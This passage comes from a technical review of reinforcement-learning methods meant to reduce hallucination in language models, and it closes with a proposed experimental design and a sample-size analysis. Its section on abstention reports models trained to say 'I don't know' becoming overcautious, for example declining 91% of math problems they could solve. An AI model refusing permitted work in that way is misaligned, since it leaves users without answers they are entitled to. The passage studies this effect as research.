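| −0.5 | 25% confidence | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% confidence | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% confidence | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The results follow the predicted order. Wei, Yang and colleagues prefer a reward of 0 because it gives the highest truthfulness score, which they define as correct answers minus wrong ones. This score weighs answers exactly as a reward of 0 does, so it favours that setting. A hospital might choose +0.5 instead, accepting fewer correct answers to get fewer wrong ones.

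### Checking each step of the chain

A reward for the final answer can't distinguish a chain that recalls true facts from one that reaches the right answer by way of a false statement. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, address this with a method called FSPO, which checks every sentence of the chain against Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A sentence $z_j$ scores $f(z_j) = 1$ if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait". The reward for a rollout with $N$ sentences is

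$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(z_j)$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

FSPO also reverses the sign of the advantage for false sentences in a successful rollout and true sentences in an unsuccessful one, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. For example, if a rollout has an advantage of +1.29 but includes a statement that the passages contradict, the tokens of that statement get −1.29.

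Li and Ng trained models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. On HaluEval, where the model has to tell a correct answer from a hallucinated one, accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Li and Ng compared the trained models with the untrained ones but ran no dedicated prompting baseline.

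The HaluEval scores suggest that the test measures more than knowledge. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 38.4% without FSPO training, and a distilled model of the same size scored 11.6%. A model would rarely do so badly just by not knowing the answers. These models may have failed to state their choices in a form the grader could read, in which case some of FSPO's gain could come from learning the format.

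In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare FSPO with plain GRPO more strictly, training three models with each method on the same data and settings. On three tests of hallucination, FSPO beat GRPO in six of nine comparisons, but its average lead was only half a point. On TruthfulQA, one model did five points worse with FSPO. Plain GRPO beat the untrained model in all nine comparisons, so a correctness reward doesn't worsen every measure of hallucination. Shi and colleagues found harm to abstention, while these tests mostly measure whether a model can give or recognise a right answer.

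Hu, Hu and colleagues also looked for the source of false steps in Qwen3-4B-Instruct's wrong answers. They had a stronger model find the step where each chain went wrong. If that step misstated a fact, they asked the smaller model about the fact on its own. In nearly 70% of the wrong answers, the smaller model got something wrong that it answered correctly in isolation.

Their own method therefore rewards steps that agree with the model's other rollouts, which requires no outside evidence. After training, the share of all problems that the model got wrong in this way fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. But the method would also reward a false belief that the model held consistently. To limit this, agreement with a correct rollout counts four times as much as agreement with a wrong one.

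Checking the whole chain can also make a model worse at some tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded models for the truth of every claim in the chain. The models became better at answering from a supplied document but worse on LongFact, a test of long answers from memory. One possible reason is that the checker penalised tentative ideas that the model later corrected, even though a good chain should include them.

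### Comparing thinking with direct answers

Wang and colleagues found that thinking often turns a correct direct answer into a wrong one, and they designed a training method called MARGO to discourage this. Ordinary GRPO scores each chain only against other chains, so the best chain gets a positive advantage even on a question where thinking makes the model worse. MARGO puts thinking and direct rollouts for the same question into one group, so the chains are also scored against the model's direct answers.

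Let $\mu_T$ be the average reward with thinking, $\mu_N$ the average without it, and $\alpha$ the share of rollouts that think. The group's average is then $\alpha\mu_T + (1-\alpha)\mu_N$. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, a thinking rollout with reward $r$ has the advantage

$$r - \alpha\mu_T - (1-\alpha)\mu_N = (r - \mu_T) + (1-\alpha)(\mu_T - \mu_N)$$

The first term on the right is the advantage the chain would have if compared only with other chains. The second is negative when thinking does worse than answering directly, which lowers the advantage of every chain for that question. Direct rollouts get the opposite adjustment, $-\alpha(\mu_T - \mu_N)$.

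MARGO uses six thinking rollouts and two direct ones, and scores a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1, apart from a small format bonus. Suppose all six thinking rollouts are wrong and both direct ones are right. Normalizing the rewards within the group gives each thinking rollout an advantage of −0.58 and each direct one +1.73. An ordinary GRPO group of eight wrong thinking rollouts would have produced no training signal.

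The extra term has less effect than it appears to from the formula, because it is the same for every chain on a given question. It therefore acts like a change in the baseline, which doesn't alter the average update. The model also can't respond by thinking less often, because the prompt sets the mode. Any advantage over GRPO more likely comes from dividing by the standard deviation, or from the direct rollouts, which train the same weights. A useful further test would be to train both modes but average their rewards separately.

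The table gives average accuracy over six sets of factual questions.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, direct mode | 20.3% | 25.7% |
| Untrained, thinking mode | 22.8% | 27.6% |
| Untrained, a classifier picks the mode | 21.5% | 26.6% |
| GRPO with thinking rollouts only | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| MARGO | 25.5% | 29.6% |

The training runs used the same questions, which Wang and colleagues had selected because one mode did much better on them than the other. When they instead trained the smaller model with MARGO on randomly chosen questions, its average was 22.8%, no better than before training. In one of their examples, the model before MARGO training correctly answered without thinking that Australia administers Christmas Island, but after thinking it confused the island with British territories and named the United Kingdom. After MARGO training, it still answered Australia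 when it thought first.

Wang and colleagues didn't try other prompts, so the closest thing to a prompting baseline is the untrained thinking mode. The lack of other prompts matters because MARGO's gains are small. On PopQA, it beat untrained thinking by about 1.5 points on both models. Zhang and colleagues' structured prompt raised R1's score on the same set by 5.6 points without training, although some of that gain may have come from formatting.

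### Rewards from the model's own activations

Checking the claims in a long answer usually takes a person or a model with web search, which is too slow and expensive for millions of rollouts. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026) notes that language models used as judges can be slow and poorly calibrated to the task. It describes a cheaper source of reward, called RLFR. This method estimates whether a statement is true using probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations.

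Goodfire, an interpretability company, had Gemini 2.5 use web search to check statements by Google's Gemma 3 12B, then trained probes on the results. During reinforcement learning, one probe finds claims in Gemma's text and another flags the likely falsehoods. Gemma corrects or retracts each flagged claim mid-answer, and other probes score the repair to give the reward. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma can't raise its score by changing its activations without changing what it writes. About 360 training steps cost $2,500, which would pay for only three to five steps with Gemini as the judge.

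On 999 test prompts, the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only about 10 points of this came from Gemma making fewer false claims in the first place. The repairs themselves contributed 12.5 points, and the repairs' effect on later text contributed 35, since an early correction stops the model from building on a mistake.

Goodfire also tested the untrained Gemma model with the same probes and the same prompts to correct itself as it wrote. This setup leaves Gemma's weights unchanged, but it isn't purely a prompting baseline because the probes were trained on checked statements. It reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, more than half of the full system's reduction, so much of the improvement came from an external aid. Of that 31%, 24.9 points came from the effect of corrections on later text.

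### Fewer errors or fewer answers

A model can give fewer wrong answers just by abstaining more often, so any reduction in wrong answers should be checked against the change in abstentions. In *TruthRL*, when the models had no retrieved documents, the whole reduction in wrong answers under the three-way reward came from extra abstentions. Correct answers fell slightly for Llama and by four points for Qwen.

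But the models were good at choosing when to abstain. After training, Llama attempted 51.5% of the questions instead of 85.2%. If it had skipped questions at random, its correct answers would have fallen from 32.1% to about 19%. They fell only to 31.0%, while its wrong answers fell by 32.6 points. On the CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the two-way reward was wrong nearly every time, even with documents to read, while the one trained with the three-way reward abstained on 84.5%.

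Fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" made it overcautious. With a method called R-Tuning, the Llama model learned to decline factual questions that it had failed 256 times in a row. It then also declined 91% of the school-level math problems in GSM8K, most of which it could solve before. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% of them and got 84.6% right, slightly more than the original model's 83.0%.

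Reinforcement learning can still make a model too cautious for a user's purposes. Wang, Yang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had a higher expected reward than declining only above 10% confidence. Before training, Qwen3-4B was right on about 4% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted. After one version of the training, its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0% of all questions, but its correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%. It declined 94% of the questions, and about seven in eight of its remaining answers were wrong. Declining is the right policy for a model that can answer so few of the questions correctly, but its recall of facts hadn't improved.

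Another worry with longer answers is that the model becomes vague. Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded a long answer only if every claim in it was true, and penalized answers that gave little information. In one version they scored only the final answer, and in another they scored a summary of the reasoning instead. The table shows the average number of claims per answer for Qwen3-4B on two tests of long factual answers, calculated from the published totals and accuracy.

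| Training | FactScore, true | FactScore, false | LongFact, true | LongFact, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.8 | 11.8 | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| Final answer scored | 2.7 | 2.5 | 10.8 | 0.4 |
| Summary of reasoning scored | 6.1 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 0.4 |

On LongFact, the objection is largely right. The model made about two fewer false claims per answer, but also six to ten fewer true ones. On FactScore, where most of its claims had been false, the version that scored a summary gave more true claims and far fewer false ones, even though the trained models declined about 30% of the questions. Rewarding the number of claims made the answers longer but less accurate.

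The objection is weaker against the other methods. Wang and colleagues count an abstention as wrong, so MARGO's higher scores can't come from declining to answer more often, and its responses were between 5% shorter and 1.5% longer than before. Li and Ng found that FSPO and plain GRPO produced chains of similar length, but FSPO's contained fewer unsupported statements.

Caution learned in training may also work only when the prompt asks for it. In a separate experiment, Wang, Yang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half of the training prompts. The model learned to decline when given the instruction, but when tested without it, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, by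 contrast, GPT-5 mini often abstained in thinking mode without such an instruction, so training can make abstention a default.

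## Designing one experiment that separates the two views

Each published experiment leaves out an important comparison. Some don't test the untrained model with a good prompt, and others don't test the trained model with its chain of thought suppressed. Anyone with a training budget and an open-weight model (its weights are free to download) could make both comparisons by starting every run from the same checkpoint, or saved copy of the weights.

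### The procedure

The starting checkpoint should be an instruct model that hasn't learned to write long chains. Qwen3 models are convenient because they have a thinking switch, but they have already been trained to reason, so their "before" scores would reflect that training. A small model is enough, because when Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to answer Natural Questions directly, accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points at every size from 7 to 72 billion weights.

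1. Collect factual questions with known answers and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
2. Search for the chain-of-thought prompt that gives the fewest wrong answers on the training questions, and confirm it on the validation set.
3. Train one copy of the checkpoint by reinforcement learning, with that prompt in place and a chain before every answer.
4. Train a second copy on the same questions with the same reward, but make it answer directly.
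5. Train a third copy by supervised fine-tuning on the questions and their correct answers.
6. Test the starting checkpoint and all three copies, both answering directly and with the prompt and a chain.

The four conditions use two models, the starting checkpoint and the chain-trained copy. Both get the same prompt, so they differ only in their weights. Running the chain-trained copy without the prompt would also show whether it now reasons without being asked.

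The other two copies are controls. The direct-answer copy shows how much a model improves just from being rewarded for correct answers, and the fine-tuned copy shows how much it improves from seeing the questions and answers. Both also need to be tested with a chain of thought. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) found that the gains from training Qwen3-4B without thinking didn't consistently carry over when thinking was on.

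### An invented example

Suppose the experiment gave the invented results below. Each number is the percentage of test questions that a version answered wrongly. Every version abstained on 10% of the questions.

| Version | Direct | With a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 40% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning through the chain | 31% | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning on direct answers | 33% | 28% |
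| Supervised fine-tuning | 39% | 34% |

Wrong answers fall by 18 points, from 40% when the untrained model answers directly to 22% when the trained model uses a chain of thought. If the chain is added first, it removes 6 points and training removes the other 12. If training comes first, it removes 9 points even when the model answers directly, and the chain removes the other 9. The chain therefore removes 3 more points after training than before, and those 3 points appear only when the two are combined. Training should reduce wrong answers by 12 points for someone who already uses a good prompt and by 9 for someone who needs direct answers.

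These results would support a mixture of the two views. With the same starting scores of 40% and 34%, other results would point elsewhere:

| Direct, after training | With a chain, after training | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34% | Patch view: training added nothing to the prompt |
| 40% | 22% | Weak integration: only the chains improved |
| 23% | 22% | Strong integration: direct answers hardly need the chain |
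| 28% | 22% | Training helped equally in both modes, perhaps for reasons unrelated to reasoning |
| 45% | 38% | Training changed the model's tendencies for the worse |

The controls could change any of these interpretations. In the invented results, the direct-answer copy gets 33% wrong without a chain, so practice at answering could account for 7 of the 9 points that seemed to carry over from reasoning. With a chain, it gets 28% wrong, compared with 22% for the chain-trained copy. That 6-point difference is the best evidence in the example for the integration view. If the direct-answer copy had also reached 22%, the chain would look like a patch on a model that had improved for another reason.

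This is a realistic worry. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, training in direct mode raised its average accuracy by 1.0 points, and training in thinking mode raised its thinking score by 0.3 points.

If the fine-tuned copy matched the chain-trained copy's 31%, seeing the questions and answers would be enough to explain the carry-over. Yang and colleagues' three models came close to this on PopQA, where fine-tuning gave them 73% to 96% of the gain from reinforcement learning on direct answers, but on Natural Questions it gave them less than a fifth. The result of this control can therefore depend on the choice of questions.

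### Making the comparison fair

PopQA covers a small set of relations, such as who directed a film, so a model may learn what a typical answer looks like. The test set should use different relations from the training set, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The experimenter should also choose the test questions before seeing any model's answers, because a model that is retested on questions it got wrong will get some of them right by chance.

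The prompt search needs the same questions and scoring as the training, and as many sampled answers. Otherwise, the 12 points may only reflect how little work went into the prompt. The program from *GEPA* could run the search. A shorter search on the trained model is worthwhile too, since the phrase "think step-by-step" still helped Ma and Hewitt's model after training.

Prompted and trained chains should have the same token limit, or the effect of longer thinking could be mistaken for the effect of better thinking. The amount of training is harder to match, because Wang and colleagues' models averaged about 1,100 tokens per TriviaQA question in thinking mode, roughly a hundred times the length of a ten-token answer. It seems best to match the number of rollouts first, then keep training the direct-answer copy until its validation score levels off. With little extra work, the experimenter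 could also run the filler test before and after training.

Responses in the direct-answer condition also have to omit visible reasoning. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking Inertia* that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with thinking disabled, still wrote visible reasoning in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended tasks. Strict instructions to give only the answer raised the share of answer-only responses from near zero to about 40% across five models, but lowered accuracy by about 15 points. The accuracy measured for direct answers therefore depends on how the experimenter suppresses the reasoning.

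The safest approach is to force short answers, as Ariel and colleagues did, and to do so in the same way for every version. Scores for requested answers should appear beside the scores for forced ones. Short factual questions help, because Lei and colleagues found that models more readily give a bare answer to fact-like questions than to open-ended ones.

Differences in abstention can hide differences in recall. In Thakur and colleagues' tests without wiki pages, thinking made models abstain much less often but raised their answer accuracy by only 1.1 points on average. In the invented example, a trained model that got 22% wrong and abstained on 28% would be right on the other 50%, the same as before training.

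To hold abstention equal, the experimenter can sample eight answers per question and use their agreement as a measure of confidence. The experimenter then withholds the least certain answers from each version until all of them abstain as often as the most cautious one. Repeating this at several abstention rates gives a curve for each version, showing how many wrong answers remain at each rate. In both reinforcement learning runs, the training reward should score abstentions separately from wrong answers.

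The grader needs separate labels for answers that are correct, partly correct or wrong, for abstentions, and for denials that something exists. Calderon and colleagues found in early tests that a "partially correct" label made their grader more stable. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, thinking turned 372 abstentions into denials and only 51 the other way.

People should then check a sample of answers from every condition, without knowing which condition each came from. Yang and colleagues' grader showed a gain 6 points larger than their human graders did, more than the 5-point difference this experiment aims to detect. The scoring rule can also reverse a result. After Ma and Hewitt's training, the extra phrase raised recall on Natural Questions by 1.6 points but lowered exact match by 3.1.

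### How many questions it takes

Every version answers the same questions, so the analysis can compare them question by question. McNemar's test does this for yes-or-no outcomes, here whether an answer is wrong. It ignores questions with the same outcome in both conditions. Let $b$ be the number that go from wrong to not wrong, and $c$ the number that go the other way. If the conditions don't really differ, each change is equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) gives the exact version, which for unequal counts is

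$$p = 2\Pr\left(B \le \min(b,c)\right), \qquad B \sim \text{Binomial}\left(b+c, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose the answers to 125 of 625 questions change, 78 for the better and 47 for the worse. There are then 31 fewer wrong answers, which lowers the wrong-answer rate by about 5 percentage points. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.7% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

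To plan the test, let $p_d$ be the share of questions that change and $\delta$ the difference to detect. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool, uses a formula that Connor published in 1987:

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p_d} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

A 5% significance level gives $z_{\alpha/2}$ = 1.96, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$, gives $z_\beta$ = 0.84. With $p_d$ = 0.20 and $\delta$ = 0.05, the experiment needs about 625 questions. A $p_d$ of 0.20 is realistic for a change of mode, since 16% to 19% of answers changed in the five Qwen3 models that Wang and colleagues tested. Training may change more answers, so a pilot run is worthwhile. If $p_d$ were 0.30, the experiment would need about 940 questions.

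Ordinary sample-size calculators can mislead here because they assume that each model answers different questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) shows that correcting for this by multiplying some calculators' output by one minus the correlation between the models gives only about half the questions needed. Testing several comparisons also requires more questions. With four main comparisons, each at a significance level of 1.25%, the number rises from 625 to about 890.

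The 3-point gain that appears only when training and the chain are combined is much harder to detect. Detecting it would take about 3,400 questions, assuming that a fifth of answers change with and without the chain, both before and after training, and that the two sets of changes are independent. A modest experiment can measure the main differences but probably can't show whether training made the chain more useful.

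Sampling several answers per question reduces the noise. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), where the questions are evenly spread in difficulty, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's average score, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The analysis should average the eight answers to each question before comparing conditions, because they don't count as eight independent questions. McNemar's test can use one answer per question, chosen in advance. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (which makes a model's choices less random) to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under study and can make the scores more variable.

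Questions about the same person or fact aren't independent either. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error. The experimenter can account for it by resampling whole groups of related questions when calculating the uncertainty.

McNemar's test compares two particular sets of weights, no matter how many questions are used. Another training run with the same settings might produce different results, so each kind of training needs several runs.

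### How the experiment can fail

| Failure | What it looks like in the data |
|---|---|
| Training questions are too easy | Reward starts near its maximum and test scores don't move |
| Questions are too hard, or the reward is too strict | Reward stays near zero |
| Reasoning leaks into direct answers | Direct responses grow longer, with working or words like "wait" |
| Training breaks one of the modes | Chains hit the token limit, or direct answers are malformed |
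| The model lists several guesses | Recall rises but exact match doesn't |
| The model only becomes more cautious | Wrong answers fall but correct answers don't rise |
| Training and test facts overlap | The fine-tuned copy improves as much as the others |
| Most changes are chance | Repeating a condition changes nearly as many answers as switching conditions |

Training can fail without any error message. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) describes a small model that already solved every training problem, so every sample got the full reward and reinforcement learning left the model unchanged. That null result would look like strong support for the patch view. Strict rewards can also weaken training. When Yang and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, Llama's accuracy on Natural Questions rose by 2 points, compared with 16 when a language model judged the answers.

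Leakage is the main danger for the direct-answer control. Zhu and colleagues found that GRPO's training signal encourages it. Among a model's answers to the same mathematics question, GRPO tended to raise the probability of those that more closely resembled thinking. To detect leakage without relying on particular words, they use the original model to measure how much more probable each response is after a thinking prompt than after a direct one. The largest model's direct responses scored higher after training than before it in 94% of pairwise comparisons, where no change would give 50%.

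A strict token limit during training should prevent most visible leakage. Changing the order in which the modes are taught helps less. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), training on long chains first and then on a mixture of both modes shortened direct responses to mathematics problems from 776 tokens to 586, which is still long enough to include plenty of reasoning.

*OraclePhys* (2026) trained a model on structural mechanics. After the model was fine-tuned on direct answers, it never finished its chain when asked to think, and every response hit the token limit. Further fine-tuning on 4,000 short chains fixed this but lowered its accuracy when answering without thinking from 74.7% to 67.3%. If the fine-tuned control breaks in the same way, its score with a chain won't be a valid measure of its knowledge. Repairing it would add another stage of training, which the other copies would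 then need too.

### What published studies have covered

No published study appears to have run the whole design. Four come close for factual questions.

| Work | Before training | After training through the chain | Direct-answer reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Direct and thinking | Thinking only | Yes | No |
| Ma and Hewitt | Direct and thinking | Thinking only | No | Yes |
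| Yang and colleagues | Direct and prompted chain | Not trained | Yes | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | One score, 0% by selection | One score | No | Yes |

Wang and colleagues come closest to this experiment, but they started from models that could already reason. Their main results also lack a direct-mode score for the model trained in thinking mode, as do Ma and Hewitt's. That score is needed to tell how much of the training carries over to direct mode. Yang and colleagues used an ordinary instruct model and ran both controls, but didn't train through the chain of thought. None of the four studies put as much effort into tuning a prompt as into training the model.

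Outside factual recall, *OraclePhys* compared reinforcement learning with and without thinking, using two versions derived from the same earlier model. The thinking version scored 70.7% and the direct version 76.0%. With only 150 questions, the 95% interval for the difference ran from 13.3 points in favour of the direct version to 2.7 points in favour of thinking. The thinking version had also been through the repair, so thinking wasn't the only difference between them.

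Ma and Hewitt released their trained weights, so anyone able to run a 20-billion-parameter model could easily obtain one missing score by testing the trained model on TriviaQA with an empty thinking block. A score near the original model's 45.2% would mean that almost all the benefit still depended on the chain of thought. A score about 10 points higher would mean that the gain had carried over to direct answers. Showing whether learning to reason caused that gain would still require the direct-answer control.
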